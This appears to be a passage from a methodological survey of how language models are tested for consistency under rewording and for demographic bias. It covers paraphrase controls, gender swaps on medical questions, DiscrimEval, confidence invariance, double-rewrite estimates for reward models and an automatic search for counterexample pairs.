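Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, found a case where a model's probabilities shifted but its answer stayed the same. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and mentioned that the laboratory floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. The model correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability of that answer was about 2.8 times lower when the floor measured 80 square metres than when it measured 10.

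The test used 155 such problems, with four versions of each, and a computer algebra system proved that the edited detail could not affect the answer. On half of the 140 problems in the main analysis, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in some version. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 23%. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the right answer. Most of these versions differ in meaning because a stated fact changes, but a proof that the fact is irrelevant is a stronger guarantee than a reviewer's opinion that two sentences mean the same thing.

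### The gap between accuracy and consistent accuracy

In the study by Faghih and colleagues, rewording questions hardly affected average accuracy, which changed by at most 7.3 percentage points for any model on any dataset. Individual answers were less stable. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote across the wordings, but only because gains and losses cancelled out: the grade for its answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed on 23% of the questions.

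The table compares ordinary accuracy with the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording. The last column shows how often human annotators agreed with the paraphrase filter.

| Question set | GPT-4.1, original wording | GPT-4.1, every wording | Qwen3 32B with reasoning, original wording | Qwen3 32B with reasoning, every wording | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
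| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 81.8% | 69.8% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% | 95.4% | 71.1% | 92.4% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 94.6% |

The drop on GSM8K is the most striking, but some of it may come from faulty paraphrases rather than the models. GSM8K is the easier of the two mathematics sets, yet consistency is much lower there than on MATH-500. All ten configurations that scored at least 94% on the original wording ended up between 67% and 74%, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning. Faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern because every model would fail on the same ones.

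GSM8K also had the most disagreement between the annotators and the filter, at 7.6% of pairs. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so if all of those disagreements were faulty paraphrases scattered at random, almost half of the questions would have at least one. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second judge model, agreement rose to about 97.7%. They report that the gap between best-case and worst-case performance remained substantial, and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell only from 3.1% to between 2.0% and 2.7%. So the instability is real, but a gap of 24 points probably overstates it.

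The researchers also had models paraphrase each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this led six of seven models to give more right answers, but often many more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 answered 12% of questions correctly, up from 9%, and 68% incorrectly, up from 40%.

### Restated theorems

FormInv takes 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. GPT-4o restated each theorem in up to eight ways, for instance by swapping the sides of an inequality or replacing "prime" with its definition. Nine models then classified each statement as true or false. DeepSeek V3 classified every wording correctly for 83.5% of the theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 54.4%.

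Much of this difference arises because errors on individual statements compound across paraphrases. In an earlier round with 50 of the theorems, the two models judged 96.4% and 86.0% of individual statements correctly. With about six paraphrases per theorem and independent errors, we would expect consistency rates of 0.964⁶, or 80%, and 0.86⁶, or 40%. The measured rates were 82% and 50%. Thomas and Thomas accept that compounding accounts for most of the difference.

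They therefore propose a conditional inconsistency rate, which is the share of theorems judged correctly in the original wording that the model gets wrong in at least one sound paraphrase. On the 84 theorems that all nine models got right in the original wording, the rate was 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This controls for the difficulty of the theorems, but one wrong answer still counts against the whole theorem, so errors still compound somewhat across paraphrases. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each statement in the 50-theorem set, nearly all of Haiku's flips recurred in most of the samples, so chance was not their main cause. The models in the middle of the range had rates too close together to rank.

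Different models also fail on different kinds of rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of the swapped inequalities wrong, while GPT-4o got none. When definitions were written out, GPT-4o failed on 10% and Sonnet on 6%. The choice of paraphrases therefore seems to affect how the models rank, although some of these groups contain only about 25 statements.

Even here, the paraphrases were hard to check. An audit of 15 statements with reworded logical connectives found that 7 were wrong, because GPT-4o had turned a one-way theorem into an "if and only if" claim. A model that correctly calls such a statement false loses a point. The paper's opening example of an equivalent pair contains a similar error, because it matches "√x > 0" with "0 ≤ √x", which differ when x is zero.

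Thomas and Thomas suggest a simple safeguard, flagging any paraphrase that most models get wrong after getting the original right. They applied it to MathCheck, a published benchmark, with four models. It flagged 4 paraphrases in 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The method misses faulty paraphrases whose truth value happens not to change. It could also discard sound paraphrases that most models get wrong because they share a shortcut. The same caution applies to the pattern on GSM8K.

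### Consistency is not correctness

All the theorems in FormInv are true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect consistency rate. To check for this, Thomas and Thomas gave each of 50 theorems a false counterpart by making one small edit, such as dropping a condition. Always answering "true" gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on the combined set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89%. Both models were more consistent on the false statements than on the true ones. Haiku gave the right answer in every wording for 82% of the false statements but only 50% of the true ones.

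A model can more easily score well on a measure that counts changed answers without checking whether they are correct. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate of the 13 models, at 1.8%, because it declined to answer 97% of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini also had a lower mismatch rate than GPT-4.1 (6.9% against 13.9%), but it was right only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for the larger model.

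A model can also give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. Rewording the question, like changing the perspective in Lopez-Paz's procedure, will not reveal a mistake that appears throughout the training corpus. The test can only detect dependence on something that differs between the wordings. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer summary would pass any test that rewords its instructions but leaves the summaries unchanged.

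### Results on newer models

Li and colleagues found no reliable effect of wording in four models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13. Their prompts describe a choice between attending to a person or animal in little danger and rescuing an object that could be damaged, such as a camera in shallow water. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once. Two other models independently checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and really differed in wording, and they accepted 262 of the rewrites.

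The share of responses that put the person or animal first fell from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek and rose from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This fits with the small changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found. The comparison uses overall rates, so it cannot show whether individual answers flipped. It could also have missed a sizeable effect, since the 95% interval for Jev ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of rewrite they tested.

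Models look less consistent when paraphrases are designed to cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) took questions from three datasets that GPT-5 had answered correctly and tested it again on paraphrases of them. A single paraphrase led to an error in 4.5% to 9.8% of cases, and at least one of several paraphrases did so for 12% to 25% of the questions. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Training a paraphraser to provoke errors may also lead it to subtly change the question.

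*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 4, on 136 elementary tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture. Each task came in four close variants, and each variant was attempted four times. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they got all 16 attempts right on an average of only 85.8% of tasks. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right on about 61% of tasks, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images.

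This is only a rough guide to consistency across wordings, because the variants keep the logic of a task but can change its answer, and repeated sampling adds failures unrelated to wording. The researchers also kept only variants that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the tasks are harder than a typical sample of simple questions.

### Open-ended answers

A program can check whether two answers match when each is a number or "true". Two paragraphs of advice almost never match word for word, so somebody has to judge whether they say the same thing.

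One way to measure consistency is to score how similar a model's answers are. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) put 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to the two models, repeating some prompts exactly and rewording others. Average consistency was between 0.932 and 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging, but two answers that share most of their content can score high even if they differ on the one point that matters, such as whether to see a doctor.

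A language model can also group the answers by meaning. If it splits equivalent answers, the tested model looks less consistent than it is, and if it merges different answers, it hides real changes. Judges can disagree even when the classification is simple. Li and colleagues had two models read each response and say which of two actions it chose. The judges agreed on 99% of responses from the commercial models but only 84% of those from the Qwen models, and the disputed responses went to further judges.

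The judge's grades may also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this with variations such as "You are an expert evaluator" and "Act as a judge". Faghih and colleagues used the same grading prompt for all versions of a question. On the factual questions, they accepted a grade only if at least three of four judges, including the two stronger ones, agreed on it. This makes it less likely that the grader caused an apparent flip, but several judges can still share a bias.

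### Confidence

The same test applies to a model's confidence. If x and x′ are two wordings of one question and y is an answer, the estimated probability ĉ that y is correct should not depend on the wording:

ĉ(x, y) = ĉ(x′, y)

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence changes when a question is reworded. They used 1,500 facts from ParaRel, with two wordings of each. They estimated confidence both by asking the model to state a probability and by drawing 16 answers and measuring how many agreed. Between wordings, the stated confidence changed by 0.025 on average and the sampled confidence by 0.163.

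The stated figure looks better only because it was almost always close to 1, whether or not the answer was right, so it could not vary much. The sampled figure varies more partly because sampling adds noise. If the true agreement rate were one half for both wordings, two estimates from 16 answers each would still differ by about 0.14 on average. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference, however. In a separate comparison of six models, the spread between wordings grew from 0.44 to 0.51 as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, although the extra samples should have reduced the noise.

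Researchers usually evaluate a model's confidence by its calibration. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Matta and colleagues point out that a constant can pass this test too. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence never changes with the wording, but that confidence does not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

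## Telling bias from general sensitivity to wording

If a model changes some of its answers when a researcher rewords the questions, it will also change some when the researcher swaps a patient's sex, because the swap is also a rewording. A changed answer on an attribute-swap pair is therefore weak evidence of bias until we know how often other rewordings change the model's answers.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace measured sensitivity to gender and to wording in general on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's sex is clinically irrelevant, then swapped every gendered word. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question without changing the gender, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is not statistically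 significant. Someone who ran only the gender swap might have wrongly concluded that the patient's sex affects about one in seven of the model's diagnoses.

A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference is significant at the 5% level, so this model probably does react to gender, though gender would not explain most of its changed answers.

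All of these changed answers violate counterfactual invariance, but their cause affects who is harmed and what to do about it. General instability should harm men and women about equally, and the remedy is to make the model more consistent. A bias favours one sex, and it could remain even if the model became more consistent overall.

### Why every edit is a compound edit

A model gets information about a patient's sex only from the text. To change the patient from male to female, a researcher can replace "male" with "female", change the pronouns, choose a new name or mention a husband. These edits convey the same fact but change different tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and the model may respond differently to each.

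Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment, because it combines the factor under study with a particular way of delivering it. Causal inference usually assumes that every version of a treatment has the same effect. When that assumption fails, "the effect of sex on the diagnosis" has no single value. A researcher can then define the edit more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across many versions, or accept an average over versions. Yang and colleagues use an average, so their results describe the edits they tested, not gender itself.

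Prompts meant to differ only in a person's demographic details sometimes differ in other ways too. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, released DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to award a scholarship or give someone priority for a kidney transplant. The main version has 70 scenarios and states each person's age, race and gender. A language model wrote the variants and also changed other parts of the text. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, removed the race terms from sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, and the remaining texts still differed in 91% of the sets. One scenario calls 30-year-old male military recruits "young" if they are Black, Asian or Hispanic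 and "not young" if they are white or Native American. Others have typing errors in the version for one group but not in the version for another.

### The matched-paraphrase control

The control in *Compared to What?* is a paraphrase that keeps the prompt's meaning but changes about the same share of tokens as the swap. For each prompt, the researchers measure the share of tokens the swap changes, then give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to paraphrase the original to within half a percentage point of that share. In one 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase did too, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

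The tested model reads the original prompt p, the swapped version p′ and the paraphrase p″. Let d be a divergence between two distributions over answers, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each case i, the researchers calculate

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″)

and use a one-sided paired t-test to see whether the average of Δ_i is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are close calls in which any edit moves the answer, and comparing the two edits within a case removes much of that variation. A flip rate gives only one number for the whole dataset, so for this measure they draw 1,000 random resamples of the cases and count how often the swap fails to exceed the paraphrase.

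The flip rate can depend on how much of the text a paraphrase changes. As the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a swap with a paraphrase of a very different size would therefore be misleading, because the swap would look too harmless if the paraphrase were much larger and too harmful if it were much smaller.

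The researchers also checked that the test can detect a real effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer to this question, had little or no effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

### MedPerturb, mutual information and phi

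The control changes how a published result should be read. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 clinical texts made by altering cancer patients' queries, Reddit posts about health and exam-style cases. Some edits swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ("wow", "really"), or turned the case into a dialogue or a summary. Four language models and 36 medical students answered three questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed tests or other resources. The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the students were.

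They measured sensitivity by mutual information, which expresses how much the answer before an edit tells us about the answer after it. Let p_ab be the share of cases with answer a before the edit and b after it, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Let p_a· be the overall share of answer a before the edit and p_·b the overall share of answer b after it. Then

MI = Σ p_ab ln[p_ab / (p_a· p_·b)]

The value is zero if the two answers are independent, and a higher value is supposed to indicate more stable decisions. But a model that reversed every answer would score as high as one that kept every answer.

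Mutual information also depends on how evenly the answers are split. A model whose answers never change with the wording scores ln 2, or 0.693, if it answers yes to half the cases, but only 0.056 if it answers yes to 99% of them. This is a problem for MedPerturb because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources. Their low scores may partly reflect one-sided answers rather than unstable ones.

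The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (p_11 p_00 − p_10 p_01) / √(p_1· p_0· p_·1 p_·0)

It equals 1 when every answer stays the same and −1 when every answer reverses, so it distinguishes these two cases, which mutual information does not. It is no more useful than mutual information when nearly all the questions get the same answer.

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style comparisons on 100 of the original texts with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. After correction for multiple testing, the edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only five tests, all of them for colourful language in the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, that model's flip rate was 17 percentage points higher after colourful edits than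 after paraphrasing. This result is a little uncertain, because the colourful edits typically changed more than half of the tokens and many of the paraphrases changed fewer than they should have. Swapping or removing gender did not have a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing in either model.

The count of 5 significant results in 120 tests overstates the evidence against an effect, because 72 of the tests use mutual information, phi or the flip rate. In the researchers' own simulations, these measures detected moderate effects hardly more often than they produced false positives. The 48 tests based on divergences are more informative, and none of those on gender was significant either. The reanalysis also leaves out GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, both of which were in the original study.

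A simpler control, running the same prompt repeatedly to see how much the answers vary, would have missed most of the general sensitivity to wording. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling, including two gender swaps on the 70B model. Only two of those 14 also showed more change than a paraphrase on at least one measure. The two comparisons use somewhat different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

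### When the changes all go one way

A swap can do more harm than a paraphrase even if both change the same number of answers. Suppose a model reads notes on 100 men and recommends a clinic visit for 50 of them. When the notes are paraphrased, five recommendations change from yes to no and five from no to yes, so the total stays at 50. When the men in the original notes are changed to women, ten recommendations change from yes to no and none from no to yes, so the total falls to 40.

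| | After the paraphrase | After the gender swap |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mutual information | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Visits recommended | 50 | 40 |

The flip rates are equal, and the swap looks slightly more stable than the paraphrase on the other two measures. Yet the women get a fifth fewer appointments than men with the same notes. Divergences have the same weakness, because they measure how far the probabilities move but not in which direction.

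A signed regression coefficient captures the direction. Let y be the log-odds of an answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. Let Δ_i now be the value of y for the swapped text minus its value for the control text, and let d_i be +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made them male. The model is

Δ_i = β d_i + ε_i

where ε_i is the part that the direction of the swap doesn't explain. Since d_i² is always 1, the least-squares estimate of β is just the average of d_i Δ_i. Random changes tend to cancel in this average. If there are equally many swaps in each direction, so does any change that they share. For example, suppose that swaps to female lower the log-odds by 0.7 on average and swaps to male raise them by 0.3. The estimate is −0.5. The remaining fall of 0.2, perhaps due to clumsy editing, is common to both directions and drops out.

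Yang and colleagues used this method on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked for the person's profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, an effect far too consistent to be chance. But the share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase.

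The answers hardly changed because the models were nearly certain about most of the biographies. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. If a model had given "professor" a probability of 50%, the same shift would have lowered it to 38%. The bias is real, but its effect on the answers depends on how many close calls a task contains. There are few when sorting professors from nurses, but there might be many when ranking similar job applicants.

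### DiscrimEval and the question of direction

The lack of a signed test weakens Yang and colleagues' result on DiscrimEval. Tamkin and colleagues had reported that Claude 2.0 discriminated both for and against some groups in certain settings. Yang and colleagues ran DiscrimEval's 70 scenarios on the two Llama models, comparing a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that each changed his age, race or gender. Describing the person as Black raised the 70B model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, on either model or by any of the five measures. They conclude that the demographic effect is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

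This goes further than the tests support, because none of the five measures accounts for the direction of a shift. The figure of 1.00 is a signed average over 70 scenarios, and random reactions to wording would tend to cancel out in such an average, as they do in the regression. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression suits DiscrimEval less well because every contrast uses the same reference profile. They could still have compared the average signed shift for each profile with that for its paraphrases.

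That comparison would be necessary because paraphrases can also push a model's answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated Q-Pain, an older study of racial disparities in pain treatment, with GPT-2 Large. After correction for multiple testing, the probability of refusing treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups and in 18 of 28 comparisons between an original text and its matched paraphrase.

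The flaws in DiscrimEval's texts also complicate this comparison. If a contrast changes the race but also introduces typing errors and alters descriptions, it changes more tokens, and the matched paraphrase may then change more tokens too. The demographic effect would then have to exceed a larger control effect.

Christian and Mazor avoided these flaws by rebuilding the benchmark from fixed templates. They dropped five faulty scenarios, including one that asked whether to suspend somebody's account, where a yes is bad for the person. Combining the remaining 65 scenarios with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts that were identical apart from race, gender and the associated grammar. They also wrote a version of each scenario without race or gender. Race and gender helped to predict the responses of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 even after they controlled for the model's response to this neutral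 version. Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. They did not include a paraphrase control, but they used the same 65 templates for every group, so quirks of a single scenario are unlikely to explain the results.

Another of their experiments shows that signed and unsigned measures can diverge widely, because an instruction can change a model's answers a lot without clearly favouring any group. They gave Qwen both the full scenario and a version without race or gender, and told it to consider only the second. Race and gender then had no significant effect on its answers, but its log-odds differed by 3.81 on average from those it gave when it saw only the neutral version. Without the instruction, the average difference was 1.34.

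### What a null result leaves open

The paraphrase control can be too strict, because faulty paraphrases like those in FormInv can legitimately change the answer, which raises the baseline. Such faults are hard to avoid in medicine. One paraphrase changed only a single word, but a "fairly intense" ache may still sound slightly worse to a doctor than a "somewhat intense" one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from the control, not as evidence that the bias is absent.

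A bias must also be larger for the test to detect it in a less stable model. A very erratic model could have a considerable gender bias and still pass, because paraphrasing the questions would change just as many of its answers, but the bias would be no less harmful to patients. On MedQA, the 70B model was about twice as stable as the 8B model, and only the 70B model had a detectable gender effect.

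The MedPerturb analysis used only 100 texts and DiscrimEval only 70 scenarios, so both could easily miss moderate biases. To argue that a bias is negligible, a researcher would need a confidence interval for the difference between swap and paraphrase that excludes any bias large enough to matter. The more sensitive measures also require next-token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not release and which are of little use when the answer is several paragraphs long.

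### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Some of the difference between two answers comes from the random choice of tokens. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describe a way to keep that randomness the same in both runs. A language model gives every possible next token w a score ℓ(w). Sampling from the model is equivalent to adding an independent random number U(w) to each score, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and choosing the token with the highest total:

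next token = argmax_w [ℓ(w) + U(w)]

To compare two prompts, one uses the same values of U for both. Any difference in the output must then come from the scores.

Suppose a model says yes to one version of a question with probability 0.70 and to the other with probability 0.65. If we sample the two answers independently, they will differ 44% of the time. If we sample them using the same random noise, they will differ only 5% of the time, which is exactly the change in probability. Even if the prompts are identical, independently sampled answers will differ 42% of the time, while answers sampled with shared noise will never differ.

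Ravfogel and colleagues developed the method for changes to a model's internal workings. They infer noise that could have produced a text the model has already written, then change the model and generate the text again with the same noise. They found that interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions. Different sampling mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts, so the result depends on which mechanism one assumes.

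Shared noise doesn't separate the effect of gender on the scores from the effect of wording, so it complements the paraphrase control but cannot replace it. It is also difficult to use with a commercial model whose sampling the researcher can't control. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied substantially between calls even with the same prompt and a fixed seed, so they averaged 50 calls.

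### Rewriting twice

One can also try to cancel the incidental changes instead of comparing a swap with a separate paraphrase. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) do this in *RATE* for reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses. To measure how an attribute affects the score, they ask a language model to rewrite a response, changing only that attribute. But the model also tends to fix typing errors and tidy the style, so they have it rewrite the result to restore the attribute, then compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites should have the same tidying because both have been through the model.

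For a response y that starts out with the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The researchers tested the method on film reviews, using the attribute "starts with a vowel", which should not affect the score. They added typing errors only to reviews that had it. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. A comparison of these two texts suggests that an initial vowel costs 2.0 points. The second rewrite, again starting with a vowel but free of errors, also scored −5.6, so the corrected estimate is zero. As the researchers added more errors across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to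 it.

Simply comparing real reward models' scores for long and short responses suggested a much stronger preference for length than double rewriting did. Some of the "length bias" that people attribute to these models may come from other differences between long and short responses.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same, on average, in both directions. If a rewriter made patients sound more anxious whenever it made them female, the estimate would mix the effect of gender with the effect of anxiety. The proof also assumes that the unwanted changes have an effect on the score that doesn't depend on the attribute and simply adds to the attribute's own effect. Someone still has to judge whether the rewrites changed the right thing, because there is no correct version to compare them with.

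### Templates and unusual wording

Fixed templates prevent accidental differences of the kind found in DiscrimEval, but the choice of template can affect the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, edited published templates by hand without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise.

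Templates can also produce sentences that people rarely write. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial terms into sentences and had models classify the sentiment. In a set of neutral job descriptions, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", all ten fine-tuned models misclassified sentences as positive less often when they mentioned white people than when they mentioned other groups. In a second set, most of the models also misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when they mentioned white people. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the models are biased against white people.

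The researchers doubt this and suggest that the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often specify that a president or chief executive is Black but seldom that one is white. "White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and models may make more errors on unusual text. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly. Doing so would probably require training a model from scratch on text in which everyone's race is mentioned equally often. The pattern might also arise because people writing on the web tend to mention whiteness when they discuss racism.

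If markedness is the cause, a paraphrase matched only on the amount of text changed would not control for it. "A White cartoonist" and "a professional cartoonist" may change the same number of tokens, but the second phrase is much more ordinary. The control would also have to match how unusual the edited text is.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that mentions no race, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO". Comparing the two would help to show the effect of stating the default, although "a CEO" does not refer only to white people. Researchers could also use real texts and take people's race from separate records. This avoids the strange phrasing that comes from inserting race, but the texts then differ in much more than race.

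## How counterexample pairs are found

The most direct way to get two similar inputs with different answers is to ask people to write them. In 2019, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to revise film reviews to reverse the sentiment while changing as little of the text as possible. A classifier trained on the original reviews often failed on the revised ones, and one trained on the revised reviews often failed on the originals. Researchers call a dataset that includes both versions counterfactually augmented data. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to testing. They asked experts to take test examples from ten existing datasets and make small edits, most of which changed the right answer. They called each group of edited examples a contrast set, and models often scored much lower on these than on the original tests.

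Handwritten pairs take a lot of work to produce, and they cover only the differences the writer thought of. They also may not be counterexample pairs, because the writer doesn't know which inputs the model represents as nearly the same. Du and colleagues search for counterexample pairs automatically with a method called causal-guided active learning. They take a dataset with known answers, find pairs that a model seems to confuse, sort the pairs into groups and have a second language model describe the bias in each group.

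### The selection criteria

The search assumes that, in a large enough dataset, an example will have a partner with the same superficial features but a different meaning. For instance, if the longer of two responses is better in one comparison, the longer response should be worse in another. A model that mainly encodes length will have similar hidden states for both comparisons, even though their correct answers differ.

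The search therefore starts from counterexample pairs, whose hidden states have similarity above τ but whose correct answers have similarity below α. Three more criteria narrow the selection. Let Y be the correct answer, Ŷ the model's answer, and p̂_j the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on example j.

The predictive criterion rules out pairs that the model cannot handle at all, by requiring at least one right answer:

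Sim(Ŷ_i, Y_i) > β or Sim(Ŷ_j, Y_j) > β

The influential criterion concerns the example that the model gets wrong:

p̂_j < τ_p, where Sim(Ŷ_j, Y_j) < α

The model must have given the correct answer a low probability, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the bias had a strong effect. The typical criterion requires similar answers to both examples, because a bias that pushes towards one answer is easier to describe:

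Sim(Ŷ_i, Ŷ_j) > β

Du and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. They used only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so the similarity between two answers is 1 if they match exactly and 0 otherwise. They took each hidden state from the top layer at the last token of the prompt, and compared hidden states by cosine similarity.

### A worked example

Du and colleagues illustrate the method with a judge that compares two responses about antitrust law. The judge picks the first response, and when the two are swapped, it picks whichever is now first. Suppose such a judge makes four comparisons, all with similar hidden states, and we set τ_p to 0.2.

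| Comparison | Better response | Judge's choice | Probability given to the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | 0.90 |
| 2 | Second | First | 0.15 |
| 3 | Second | Second | 0.60 |
| 4 | Second | First | 0.45 |

Comparisons 2, 3 and 4 have the same correct answer, so any counterexample pair must include comparison 1. Pairing it with comparison 3 fails because the judge was right both times and gave different answers. Pairing it with comparison 4 fails the influential criterion, since 0.45 is too high. Only the pair of comparisons 1 and 2 passes every test.

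With exact matching, the model gives the same answer to both examples in every selected pair, and is right on exactly one. The correct answers differ, so the model can be right at most once, and the predictive criterion requires it to be right at least once. The influential criterion adds only that the model must be confident in its wrong answer.

The typical criterion matters more when there are three possible answers, as in natural language inference. A model might correctly answer "entailment" to one example and wrongly answer "contradiction" to another whose correct label is "neutral". This pair also has one right answer and one wrong one, but the criterion excludes it because the model's two answers differ.

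### From pairs to a named bias

Next, Du and colleagues extract what the two hidden states have in common. They compare the vectors position by position. If H_ik and H_jk are the values at position k, the shared vector has the value

(H_ik + H_jk)/2 if |H_ik − H_jk| / |H_ik + H_jk| < μ, and 0 otherwise

For example, if the two vectors are (4.0, −1.0, 2.0) and (4.4, 3.0, 2.2) and μ is 0.1, the first and third positions are similar and the second is not, so the shared vector is (4.2, 0, 2.1). In the experiments on MNLI, μ was set so that only about 15% of positions counted as similar, in the hope of keeping the bias and little else.

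They then reduce each shared vector to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each pair can now be plotted as a point on a plane. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and treats isolated ones as outliers.

GPT-4 names the bias in each cluster. It reads up to 500 pairs in batches of five, along with the correct answers and the model's answers, and states which feature the model seems to rely on. A second prompt condenses these statements into at most three common patterns per cluster.

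### What the search found

On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, the method found three biases in Llama 2 that earlier researchers had identified separately: preferences for responses in a certain position, for longer responses and for certain formats. Du and colleagues also report some patterns as new, including a preference for specific details or a confident tone. Another of these, "length or complexity of a response", is hard to distinguish from the known length bias.

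On MNLI, the method recovered the word-overlap shortcut and suggested that the model also relied on speculative words in the hypothesis, such as "perhaps". These words are relevant to the task, because adding "perhaps" to a hypothesis weakens its claim, which can change whether the premise entails it. As with "not" in a film review, a reader needs them to reach the answer, but they don't determine it on their own.

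The third test used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, with "unknown" as one of the options. The text contains the answer in only some versions. In the rest, "unknown" is correct, and choosing either person may reveal a stereotype. The questions cover nine types of stereotype, including age, nationality, religion and socioeconomic status.

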